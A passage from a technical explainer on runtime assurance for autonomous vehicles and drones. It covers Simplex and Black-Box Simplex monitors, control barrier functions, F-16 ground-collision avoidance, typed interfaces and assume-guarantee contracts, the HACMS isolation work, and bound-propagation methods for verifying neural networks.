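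A region proved safe in advance also tends to be too small. Tools for analysing complicated systems usually calculate a set guaranteed to contain every state the machine could reach, but to do this they include some states it couldn't reach. If any state in the set is forbidden, the proof fails, even if the real machine could never reach that state. The monitor then intervenes where it doesn't need to.

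In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) deal with this by doing some of the proving while the system runs. Their monitor starts with a small region of states from which the fallback controller is known to recover. When the unverified controller proposes a command that would leave this region, the software tries to prove that the fallback controller could also recover from the new state. If the proof succeeds, the region grows to include that state and the command goes through. If it fails, the software can search for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region, and add it to the fallback controller. The fallback controller takes over only if both attempts fail.

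The researchers tested these "proofs on demand" on a simulated car driving round simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. Calculating an initial region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, and each later proof took less than a second. The car needed many proofs on its first lap, but after several laps the number settled at around 40. Building most of the fallback controller out of patches was much slower. Ten simulated laps took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone. The researchers recommend doing this in a simulator before deployment.

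The method can also enforce deadlines. In a second test, with two connected water tanks, the system had to refill one tank to 0.3 m within 30 time units whenever its level fell below 0.12 m. The inspection drone's rule for what to do when it loses its position has the same form, so this kind of monitor could enforce that rule as well as check it.

The racing results are weaker evidence about speed than they seem, because the model lets the car change its velocity instantly. The car therefore needs no braking distance, whereas braking distance accounts for 22.5 m of the drone's margin.

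### A plan checked at every step

Both of these approaches need a fallback controller that somebody has proved safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. In their design the monitor always holds a complete escape plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked and that keeps the system safe forever if the last command repeats. Each step works like this:

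1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller, which nobody has verified either, proposes a new plan that begins with that command.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
5. The machine carries out the first command of whichever plan the monitor now holds.

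The monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, so if the first plan is safe, the system is safe at every step, even when both controllers produce nonsense. The inspection drone's first plan could be to stay on the ground.

Like the boundary invariant, this theorem holds even for a drone that never takes off because its monitor rejects every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. Under this theorem, the unverified controller keeps full control if its commands always leave an escape open, the fallback controller always finds an escape plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real components will rarely meet all three conditions.

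In one simulation, twelve robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots still arrived, and they stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

The other simulations used groups of F-16 fighters flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback controller was a set of neural networks that served as a compressed approximation of a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had designed that system mainly for encounters between two aircraft, and the networks only approximated it, so there were good reasons not to trust them in encounters with more aircraft. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 ft apart.

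| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone failed to keep the aircraft even 500 ft apart, the limit that defines a near mid-air collision. With four, the networks alone kept the aircraft safe but sent them on long detours, while the monitor let them fly much closer to their intended routes. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a pattern something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

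Simulating each plan before accepting it takes computing time. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, a single processor would take about a second to simulate a one-minute plan for one aircraft and 16 s for fifteen, but the system chose new commands every 2 s. If a check finishes late, the system remains safe because the old plan is still valid, but the unverified controller loses control.

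The monitor's predictions also have to be right. Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model of the machine, and note that conventional control theory does too. When they added sensor noise to a simulation with seven robots, the monitor had to check every state each robot might be in. The check took only about 1.5 milliseconds, but the set of possible states grew with every step into the future because a fixed plan can't correct for errors along the way. Long escape plans are therefore harder to approve when the robots' states are uncertain.

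### Control barrier functions

Switching between two controllers can be abrupt. The drone flies at full speed until it reaches the margin, then brakes hard. A *control barrier function* lets the monitor respond more gently, by changing the proposed command only as much as is needed to keep the invariant true.

Let $b(x)$ be a number that is positive inside the recoverable region, zero on its edge and negative outside. Let $\dot b(x,u)$ be the rate at which it changes when a machine in state $x$ carries out command $u$. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy

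$$\dot b(x,u) \ge -\alpha(b(x))$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far inside the region, the right-hand side is a large negative number, so $b$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all, so the machine can't cross. The function $b$ counts as a control barrier function only if, in every state in the region, the machine can carry out at least one command that satisfies the inequality.

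For the drone, let $d$ be the distance to the boundary, $v$ the speed towards it and $u$ the acceleration towards it. Leaving out the delay and the position error, a suitable function is the distance minus the braking distance, $b = d - v^2/10$. With $\alpha(b)=b$, the inequality becomes

$$-v - \frac{vu}{5} \ge -\left(d - \frac{v^2}{10}\right)$$

At 15 m/s and 37.5 m from the boundary, this gives $u \le 0$, so the drone may hold its speed but not increase it. If it is still flying at 15 m/s at 30 m, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 22.5 m it must brake at the full 5 m/s². At each moment the monitor solves a small optimisation problem to find the allowed command closest to the proposed one.

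The distance $d$ alone would not work as a barrier function here, because its rate of change, $-v$, doesn't contain the acceleration, so the inequality would put no limit on the command. Finding a $b$ that does work means finding a recoverable region, which is the hard part of the other methods too. Wind or a modelling error can also push the machine outside the region, and the optimisation may have no solution there. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback controller for that case. If engineers can bound the disturbance, they can also require the inequality to hold for every disturbance within that bound.

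Hobbs and colleagues compared these methods on a simple simulated vehicle approaching an obstacle. All of them kept the vehicle within a similar set of states, though the barrier functions were slightly more conservative. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on how much computation a team can do before and during operation. A region proved safe in advance needs little computing during operation, but may be impossible to calculate for a complicated machine. Simulating an escape works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but it needs more computing during operation, and its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

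Some of these methods are beginning to appear in aviation standards. The standards organisation ASTM International has published F3269, a standard practice for using runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. The first version followed the Simplex architecture, and a revision allowed other kinds of filter.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

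The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16s since 2014, treating the pilot as the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. When that path comes too close to a digital map of the terrain, the system levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third shout and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

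The designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and preventing collisions third. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a sensor it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues describe this order of priorities as critical to the system's acceptance, because one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off.

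In 1995, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to determine how late the system should intervene. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 s before the last possible moment to recover. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a later intervention isn't a nuisance.

The 2016 recovery shows that the design can save an aircraft in service, but one rescue doesn't establish a success rate. Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98%, and say that knowing this figure increased test pilots' trust. If the figure means that the system works 98 times out of 100 when needed, it is excellent for a backup to a pilot who almost never flies into the ground, but far too low for an inspection drone whose unverified controller heads for the boundary several times a day.

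### When the controller is a learned model

The Black-Box Simplex theorem holds whatever the unverified controller proposes, so it would also hold for a large language model issuing flight commands. But it would guarantee only the properties that the monitor checks, and a learned controller can fail in other ways.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied such failures in a driving simulator. They corrupted a planner's high-level commands so that the car would skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its budget before reaching its goal, all without hitting anything. Each monitor faced 108 simulated drives:

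| Monitor | Missions completed | Drives entering a restricted area | Average fallbacks per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety and mission rules, predicted ahead | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The Simplex monitor made no difference because it had no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. This makes the comparison a little unfair, since a restricted area is an invariant that a Simplex monitor could enforce. The third row is more informative because that monitor checked the mission rules, though only for the present moment. It intervened about 30 times per drive, but the vehicle completed no more missions than it did without a monitor, usually because the monitor acted after the mission was already in trouble.

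The planner in these tests followed fixed rules. Tsai and Hariri also ran a pilot, with 36 drives per method, on a neural network that had learned to drive by trial and error. The network on its own did not solve the mission faults either. A pilot this small is weak evidence about how much a monitor helps a learned controller. A model that takes instructions in ordinary language could also misread them in ways that these three kinds of fault don't cover.

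### Needless and rapid interventions

Even a safe intervention restricts what the system can do. With a margin of 61.5 m, the inspection drone could hardly work on a small site. Suppose the site is 90 m wide and the drone flies straight towards one side at 15 m/s. It needs 61.5 m ahead of it, and another 33 m behind it to be sure that it isn't already outside on the other side. That comes to 94.5 m, so the monitor would never allow this flight. If the drone slows to 5 m/s, the two distances add up to 70.5 m, which leaves it 19.5 m to work in. Better navigation would free up far more space than better brakes, because 66 m of that total is position error.

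Looking further ahead can cause more needless interventions. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which presents a toolkit for building Simplex monitors into robots, includes a simulated drone whose monitor checks the next few points on its route. When the monitor checked more points, the drone stayed further from the walls. Proofs on demand involve a similar trade-off. When Maderbacher and colleagues tried to prove larger areas at once, the racing software needed 803 successful extensions instead of 2,945, but more attempts failed, and the fallback controller took over 268 times instead of 123.

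A monitor can also switch back and forth between the two controllers many times a second. When the drone reaches the margin, the fallback controller brakes until the drone is slow enough to be back inside the recoverable region, and then the unverified controller speeds it up again. This happened in one of the simulated water tanks, where the fallback controller repeatedly closed a valve that the other controller kept opening. The tank didn't overflow, but on real equipment this switching wears out parts and, in a vehicle, makes the ride unpleasant.

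The usual solution is a return rule that is stricter than the switching rule. Auto GCAS continues its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The drone's fallback controller could stay in control until the drone has stopped and turned away from the boundary. Slagel and colleagues prove that such a system remains safe as long as the return rule guarantees that $M$ holds again. They also give a proof rule for showing that the machine can get back to that condition, but only in *some* run of the fallback controller. A team that wants its drone to resume work every time would need to prove that every run gets there.

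### Nowhere safe to stop

A drone can hover and a car can pull over, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. For machines that can't stop safely, engineers look for a motion that is safe to repeat, such as circling in clear airspace for an aircraft, or an orbit that stays away from a neighbouring spacecraft. The monitor only has to check that the machine can reach such a motion, because the machine is then safe for as long as the motion continues.

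The inspection drone can't hover forever, so its escape plan has to end with a landing, and the monitor has to check that enough charge remains to reach a suitable place. A model that leaves out the battery misses this limit. One of the spacecraft models in Hobbs and colleagues includes fuel in its state for this reason. If every option leads to an unsafe outcome, the guarantee no longer holds, and the controller can at most try to limit the damage.

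### Monitors in conflict

The drone may need separate monitors for the boundary, obstacles and the battery. Even if each monitor is correct by itself, the combination can be unsafe. For example, the drone might reach a position where it can avoid a crane only by swerving left and stay inside the boundary only by swerving right. That position is in each monitor's recoverable region, but no action keeps the drone both clear of the crane and inside the boundary.

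The simplest way to resolve conflicts between monitors is to rank them. The delivery robots in *SOTER on ROS* put collision avoidance first, then the boundary, then the battery, an order the developers had to choose by hand. An aircraft system that Hobbs and colleagues describe similarly responds to the most critical threat first, as a pilot would. Ranking keeps the monitors separate and easy to verify, but the aircraft may leave its permitted area to avoid the ground. A ranking that places anything above the boundary therefore can't guarantee the boundary as an invariant.

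The alternative is to calculate one recoverable region for all the requirements together. A combined ground and mid-air collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft rejects any manoeuvre that would avoid another aircraft but hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues say that this approach produces better manoeuvres but greatly increases cost and development time. The F3269 standard allows a system to have several recovery functions, and researchers are still studying how best to design them.

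### Shared sensors

If the monitor and the unverified controller read the same wrong position, the monitor will approve the command that takes the drone across the boundary. Engineers catch many faults by adding checks on the incoming data, such as whether each sensor is still reporting and whether its values are plausible. A drone with a top speed of 15 m/s can't have moved 40 m in the last second, so the monitor can reject a reading that implies it did. But someone spoofing the satellite signal can shift the reported position by half a metre per second, slowly enough that every reading looks plausible.

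The stronger remedy is to give the monitor a source of information that the attack or fault doesn't affect. The drone could compare its satellite position with the movement measured by its accelerometers and downward camera, and widen the margin as the two diverge. Using a camera means the drone also needs a way to monitor its perception software. The margin also depends on how well the drone is assumed to brake, so the monitor must detect when the drone has left its operational envelope.

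The response to a failed sensor should depend on whether a pilot can take over. Auto GCAS disengages when a system that supports it fails, which is sensible because a conscious pilot is nearly always on board. The inspection drone has no pilot, so losing a trustworthy position should trigger its fallback controller, which can't rely on the position either. A drone that tries to hover without knowing where it is will drift with the wind, possibly across the boundary, so its engineers need a fallback that works without satellite navigation, such as an immediate landing guided by the camera and altimeter.

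## What errors do typed interfaces and contracts prevent?

The inspection drone's monitor and controllers receive its position from another program. Suppose each message contains only the numbers 30, 40 and 20. Under the usual convention for robots, the drone is 30 m east, 40 m north and 20 m above some origin. Under a convention common in aviation, it is 30 m north, 40 m east and 20 m below it. Both readings assume metres, so both are wrong if the sender meant feet.

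A typed interface adds the missing information, and each addition makes a different mistake detectable:

| Addition | Example | Mistake it makes detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Metres | Reading 20 ft as 20 m |
| Reference frame | East, north and up from the site's survey marker | Reading 20 m up as 20 m down |
| Timestamp | 14:03:07.20 | Acting on an old position |
| Error bound | At most 5 m | Using a rough estimate for precise work |
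| Source | Satellite receiver | Counting one sensor's reading as two |
| Validity state | Valid, degraded or invalid | Treating a placeholder zero as a position |

The timestamp matters because the drone keeps moving. At 15 m/s, a position that is half a second old is off by 7.5 m even if the receiver measured it perfectly. The source matters when the drone compares its satellite position with the position its camera software estimates. If that software has already used the satellite position to correct its estimate, agreement between the two is no evidence against spoofing.

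### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of a unit error in a file that had a written interface specification. During the nine-month flight, the orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation. Ground software calculated the push from each firing, and navigators used the results to predict the orbiter's path.

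According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification required thruster impulse in newton-seconds, but the ground software reported it in pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the impulse of every thruster firing by a factor of 4.45. The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars, but a later estimate put it at 57 km, below the 80 km minimum that engineers thought the orbiter could survive.

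Format errors kept the navigators from using the thruster files for the first four months. Within a week of receiving corrected files, they could see that something was wrong with the data. But they could measure the orbiter's motion only along the line of sight from Earth, and most of the thrusters' push was at right angles to it. The orbiter's own software made the same calculation in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. The investigators thought that comparing the files with those results early on might have exposed the problem. Apparently nobody had tested the ground software from end to end.

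An automatic check on units would have helped only if someone had labelled the original thruster figures correctly. If a programmer copies a figure in pound-seconds from a manufacturer's data sheet and labels it "newton-seconds", the figure will pass every later check, because types preserve a label through calculations without verifying that it was correct.

### Checks at compile time and on each message

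A compiler can check units and coordinate frames before the drone flies. If the boundary monitor accepts only positions in metres from the survey marker, the compiler rejects any code that passes it a position in feet or in another frame. The check covers every possible run and usually adds no computation in flight. Some languages also make the compiler reject a program that has no instructions for the case "no position".

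The compiler can't check values that haven't arrived yet, or software at the other end of a radio link that another team compiled from an older definition. The receiving code therefore has to check each message:

1. It checks the length and checksum, and a cryptographic code which shows that the sender holds the right key.
2. It confirms that the sender used the same message definition, including units and frame.
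3. It compares the timestamp with its own clock and discards a position that is too old.
4. It checks that the numbers are plausible and that the error bound is small enough for the task.
5. It passes on either a typed position or an explicit "no position".

Two widely used standards automate only part of this. ROS 2 is a set of open-source libraries through which the programs on a robot exchange messages. MAVLink is a compact protocol that links many drones to their ground stations. Both generate code from shared message definitions, which fix the name and number type of every field, but they leave much of the rest to convention:

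| | ROS 2 | MAVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A written convention asks for metres, seconds and radians | The definition lists units, but the generated code uses plain numbers |
| Reference frame | Many messages carry a frame name as free text | Some messages carry a frame code; for others the documentation specifies the frame |
| Age | Many messages carry a timestamp; the receiver must check it | The same |
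| Authentication | Optional | Optional, in version 2 |

MAVLink's global position message gives altitude as a whole number of millimetres, and nothing in the generated code prevents a programmer from treating 20,000 mm as 20,000 m. Each message's checksum depends partly on the names and types of its fields, so a receiver discards a message if the sender's definition differs in either. But changing only a field's unit leaves the checksum the same.

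Coordinate frame names in ROS 2 have a similar weakness. The library that converts between frames reports an error when it doesn't recognise a name. But if a programmer enters the name of an existing but wrong frame, the library returns a wrong position without warning.

Mistakes with reference frames do get into published code. *PHYSFRAME* (2021) presents a type checker that looks for them in programs written for ROS. The checker reported more than 190 errors and warnings in 180 GitHub projects, and 154 of them were genuine. That is a good rate for an automatic tool, since users soon abandon a checker that raises mostly false alarms. The count doesn't show how many of the faults would have made a robot move wrongly.

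### Contracts between components

Even a message with every field correct leaves open how far one component may rely on another. A *contract* settles this with a pair of statements $(A, G)$: what a component assumes of its surroundings, and what it guarantees in return. If $A$ is false, the component has guaranteed nothing. The drone has two contracts, with the monitor and fallback counted as part of the controller:

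| Component | Assumption $A$ | Guarantee $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Satellite signals are authentic | Position error is at most 5 m |
| Controller | Position error is at most 5 m | The drone stays inside the boundary |

Engineers may replace a component if the new contract $(A', G')$ *refines* the old one. The new component has to work wherever the old one did, and deliver at least as much there:

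$$A \Rightarrow A' \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \wedge G' \Rightarrow G$$

A receiver that guarantees an error of at most 3 m under the same assumption refines the navigation contract. A receiver that guarantees 1 m but also assumes an unobstructed view of the sky does not, because the drone flies close to steel structures, which can block that view.

*Composition* gives the contract of two connected components. When the first component feeds the second, the rule is:

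$$\text{if } A_1 \wedge G_1 \Rightarrow A_2, \text{ the pair has the contract } (A_1,\ G_1 \wedge G_2)$$

Navigation guarantees exactly what the controller assumes, so the contract for the whole drone is that it stays inside the boundary if the satellite signals are authentic. If the controller also assumed something else, such as wind below a stated speed, the drone's contract would have to include that assumption too.

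The general rule also covers components that feed each other. It first rewrites each guarantee as "if $A_i$ then $G_i$", and then sets

$$G = G_1 \wedge G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \wedge A_2) \vee \neg(G_1 \wedge G_2)$$

Because of the second half of $A$, the environment doesn't have to supply anything that the components already guarantee to each other.

When two components depend on each other's output, the argument that both work correctly can become circular. Navigation might guarantee an accurate position only if the drone never accelerates harder than 5 m/s², while the controller guarantees that limit only if the position it receives is accurate. Engineers can break the circle by induction over time. They show that both guarantees hold at take-off, and that each component's guarantee at one step depends only on what the other did at earlier steps.

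### A spoofed position that passes every check

Suppose someone near the site transmits counterfeit satellite signals that shift the drone's computed position by 40 m. The navigation program sends a message in metres, in the right frame, with a fresh timestamp, a stated error of at most 5 m and the state "valid". The cryptographic code is also correct because the navigation program did send the message, so every type check passes.

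The contracts show what has gone wrong. Because the signals are not authentic, the navigation contract guarantees nothing. The 40 m error violates the controller's assumption, so the controller's contract guarantees nothing either. The drone may therefore cross the boundary without any component having broken its contract. A tool that checks whether the contracts fit together will still correctly report that they do.

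Composing the contracts identifies precisely what the drone's safety depends on, in this case authentic signals. Someone then has to justify that assumption or remove it. To remove it, the engineers could rewrite the navigation contract so that it assumes only a working camera and accelerometers, and guarantees that the position is either accurate to within 5 m or marked "invalid". The controller would then need a safe response to "invalid", and spoofing tests would have to show that the navigation software can keep its new guarantee. The camera would also need a perception contract, which bounds its error in stated conditions.

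### Calculating with contracts

A real drone has far more than two components, and it is easy to make mistakes when composing their contracts by hand. *Pacti* (2023) presents an open-source tool that composes them automatically. According to the paper, earlier tools could verify a hierarchy of contracts but gave limited help with calculating the contract of a whole system or of a missing component. Pacti also removes internal quantities from the result, just as the 5 m disappeared from the drone's assumptions above.

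Finding a missing component's contract is called taking the *quotient*. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) describes how designers can use it, along with composition, refinement and *merging*, which combines contracts written from different viewpoints. For the drone, suppose that the receiver guarantees an error of 3 m and that the engineers count message delay as position error. A delay of $t$ seconds adds up to $15t$ metres, and the controller tolerates 5 m in all. The missing contract, for the link between them, is

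$$3 + 15t \le 5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \le 0.13\ \text{s (rounded down)}$$

At the time of the aerospace work, Pacti accepted only linear inequalities like this one. They suit budgets for error, delay or battery charge, but are awkward for expressing "the signals are authentic". *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) instead uses first-order logic, which can express everything Pacti's contracts can and more. However, no program can decide every first-order formula.

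*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses Pacti's composition to diagnose faults. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) covers contracts written in a restricted temporal logic, which can describe sequences of events as well as quantities.

Testing contracts has had less attention. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) left open whether methods for testing ordinary properties can be soundly extended to contracts. If a contract's assumption was false during a flight, that flight gives no evidence about the guarantee, so testers have to record whether each assumption held.

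Contracts can also provide the conditions that a runtime monitor checks. The engineering firm Barron Associates proposed this for unmanned aircraft, with a contract for each level of control, on a poster that the US Air Force cleared for release in 2014. One level guaranteed a stable attitude if its inputs were valid. The level above assumed a stable attitude and guaranteed that the aircraft would keep to a safe path. For mission planning, the top level, both the assumption and the guarantee read "TBD". The drone's engineers would also find that level difficult, because "photograph the right structure" is much harder to state precisely than "stay inside the boundary".

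### Isolation and the HACMS programme

All of this assumes that components affect each other only through their interfaces. If faulty camera software can overwrite the controller's memory, the controller's contract no longer guarantees its behaviour. DARPA, the US defence research agency, addressed this problem in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe in *The HACMS program*. The researchers rebuilt the software of a small open-source quadcopter, then applied the same methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

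Before the rebuild, a team of professional hackers spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, including its flight control and its communication with the ground, in a restricted language called Ivory. The Ivory compiler generates C code that can't read or write memory it shouldn't, which prevents a large class of attacks. They also proved that the quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that every acceptable message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller. The hackers had another six weeks and access to all the source code, but failed to break in.

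Rewriting everything is rarely practical, so in the next phase the researchers added an unverified camera program running on Linux. They isolated it with seL4, a *separation kernel*, a small operating-system core that divides a computer into partitions and controls all communication between them. The security-critical code, including all communication with the ground, ran in a different partition. This time the hackers started inside the Linux partition with full administrator rights. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but could not escape the partition or disturb the flight. The Little Bird's software was arranged similarly, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

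By the end, both vehicles had a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the vehicle inside a set area. In demonstrations on the Little Bird, neither malware from a disloyal maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled in a camera module could take the helicopter outside its zone.

Six weeks without a break-in is stronger evidence here than it would be by itself, because the attackers had full access to the design and proofs covered the routes they would normally have used. Without those conditions it would be modest evidence, since a better team or a seventh week might have succeeded. The proofs took much more work than the kernel. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, and its proof runs to about 480,000 lines. Writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took another eleven, not counting nine more spent on the proof tools.

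For their proofs, the researchers assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers could not touch the vehicle. The proofs also did not rule out jamming, which could still stop messages from arriving. Fisher and colleagues cite another researcher who found bugs in a C compiler that had a correctness proof. The bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. The inspection drone would have a similar gap, because an attacker could still spoof the geofence's position input.

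### Replacing and testing software through open interfaces

Isolation and standard interfaces let a team change one part of a machine without re-examining the rest. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends both code isolation and open system architecture for autonomous systems, and the US Air Force is now applying them to uncrewed aircraft. Slides in the Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) show that its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) divides the software in two. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies *flight autonomy*, which performs the basic functions of flying. Another company can supply *mission autonomy*, which makes the higher-level decisions, and connect it through an interface the government owns.

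In February 2026 the Air Force reported semi-autonomous flight tests with A-GRA on aircraft from two manufacturers, each with mission software from a different company. Smith (2026) adds in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* that one aircraft switched from one company's software to another's during a single flight. These tests are decent evidence that the software is replaceable, but they don't show that every program behaves acceptably on every aircraft.

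A shared message format does not guarantee that systems can work together. The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) defines common messages and patterns of interaction for many kinds of vehicle, but each programme chooses how to encode and transmit them, so two systems that follow the standard may still be unable to exchange a message. An older draft of a NATO standard for controlling unmanned aircraft states that compliance alone "enables, but does not achieve" full interoperability.

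The Air Force's claims about safety have become bolder. The 2025 slides said that A-GRA "minimizes" the effect of new capabilities on airworthiness, the aircraft's approved fitness to fly. When the service published the architecture in July 2026, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* said that mission software could change "without impacting airworthiness". That is true only if the flight software keeps the aircraft safe whatever commands it receives, as a runtime monitor does with an unverified controller. If the flight software's contract assumes anything about those commands, for example that none of them requires a turn too tight for the current speed, somebody has to check that each new mission program satisfies that assumption.

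A fixed interface makes that check easier because it gives testers a place to connect their equipment. They can run the mission software against a simulated aircraft, replay messages from an earlier flight, or send the flight software stale and contradictory commands. They can also give two companies' programs identical inputs and compare the results.

On the same condition, if the inspection drone had such an interface, its owner could replace the photo-planning software and keep the existing evidence about the boundary. The owner would have to redo all the tests of whether the drone photographs the right structure.

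## What can be proved about a perception network?

The inspection drone could use its camera to catch a spoofed satellite position, but only if somebody can bound the errors of the neural network that interprets the images. A network is made of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers fixed in training, adds up the results and applies a simple function, very often the rectified linear unit:

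$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

This function leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A trained network is therefore an ordinary formula, although a very long one, and mathematicians can prove things about it.

### The standard property

Most proofs about networks concern one kind of statement. For every input within a set distance of a given one, the output stays in an allowed set:

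$$\text{for all } x:\quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in Y$$

Here $f$ is the network and $x_0$ might be a photograph of a pylon, written as a list of pixel brightnesses. The distance $\|x - x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. $Y$ could be the set of outputs in which "pylon" scores higher than every other label. With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, each pixel may independently become lighter or darker by up to two of the 255 brightness steps. Researchers call this property *local robustness*.

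A verifier is a program that checks whether such a statement is true. It reports "holds", "violated" (with a counterexample, an allowed input that gives a forbidden output) or "unknown". A verifier is *sound* if the property is true whenever it reports "holds". *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as *complete* if it reports "holds" whenever the property is true. A sound verifier can still be useless, for example if it always reports "unknown". A program that always reports "holds" is complete, but it is dangerous because it also reports "holds" when the property is false.

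Testing many inputs gives neither guarantee. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest whose entrants included SobolBox, which samples inputs and then searches near the most extreme outputs. If SobolBox finds no violation, it may report "holds", which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". It gave wrong answers to two of 21 questions about computer-generated road images.

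### Bounds and splits

Take a network with one input and two neurons:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

Suppose the specification is $y \le 1.5$. It is true because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, which never exceeds 1. The method of looking for a proof that takes the least computation is *interval bound propagation*, which keeps only the lowest and highest value that each neuron can produce. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second's. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, which is not enough to prove $y \le 1.5$. The bound of 2 is sound but loose, because the intervals don't record that both neurons receive the same $x$ and so can't both output 1.

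Splitting the inputs at $x = 0$ solves the problem:

- If $0 \le x \le 1$, the second neuron outputs 0, so $y$ lies between 0 and 1.
- If $-1 \le x \le 0$, the first neuron outputs 0, so $y$ again lies between 0 and 1.

The two halves cover every input, so the property holds.

Tighter bounds can make a split unnecessary. The leading tools use *linear bound propagation*, which bounds each neuron by a straight line in $x$. For inputs between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is never above $(x+1)/2$, and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is never above $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two lines gives

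$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1$$

The $x$ cancels and leaves the exact maximum. Lines don't always give the exact maximum, though. For $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ over the same inputs, the true maximum is 0.5, but the best lines give an upper bound of 0.75.

Complete verifiers therefore usually combine the two ideas in *branch and bound*. They bound the output, discard every piece of the problem where the bound is tight enough to prove the property, and split the remaining pieces. A common way to split a piece is to pick a neuron and treat positive and non-positive inputs to it as separate cases. Splitting on each neuron can double the number of pieces, so a network with $n$ such neurons may need $2^n$ pieces, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons.

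Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, without its running time growing explosively in the worst case. One of the 2026 competition's test sets shows why. Its designer translated logic puzzles into networks, turning a puzzle with $v$ true-or-false variables and $c$ conditions into a network with $c + 2v$ hidden neurons. A counterexample to the network's property is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle. Computer scientists have looked for a method that fast for decades without finding one.

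### Collision avoidance with five inputs

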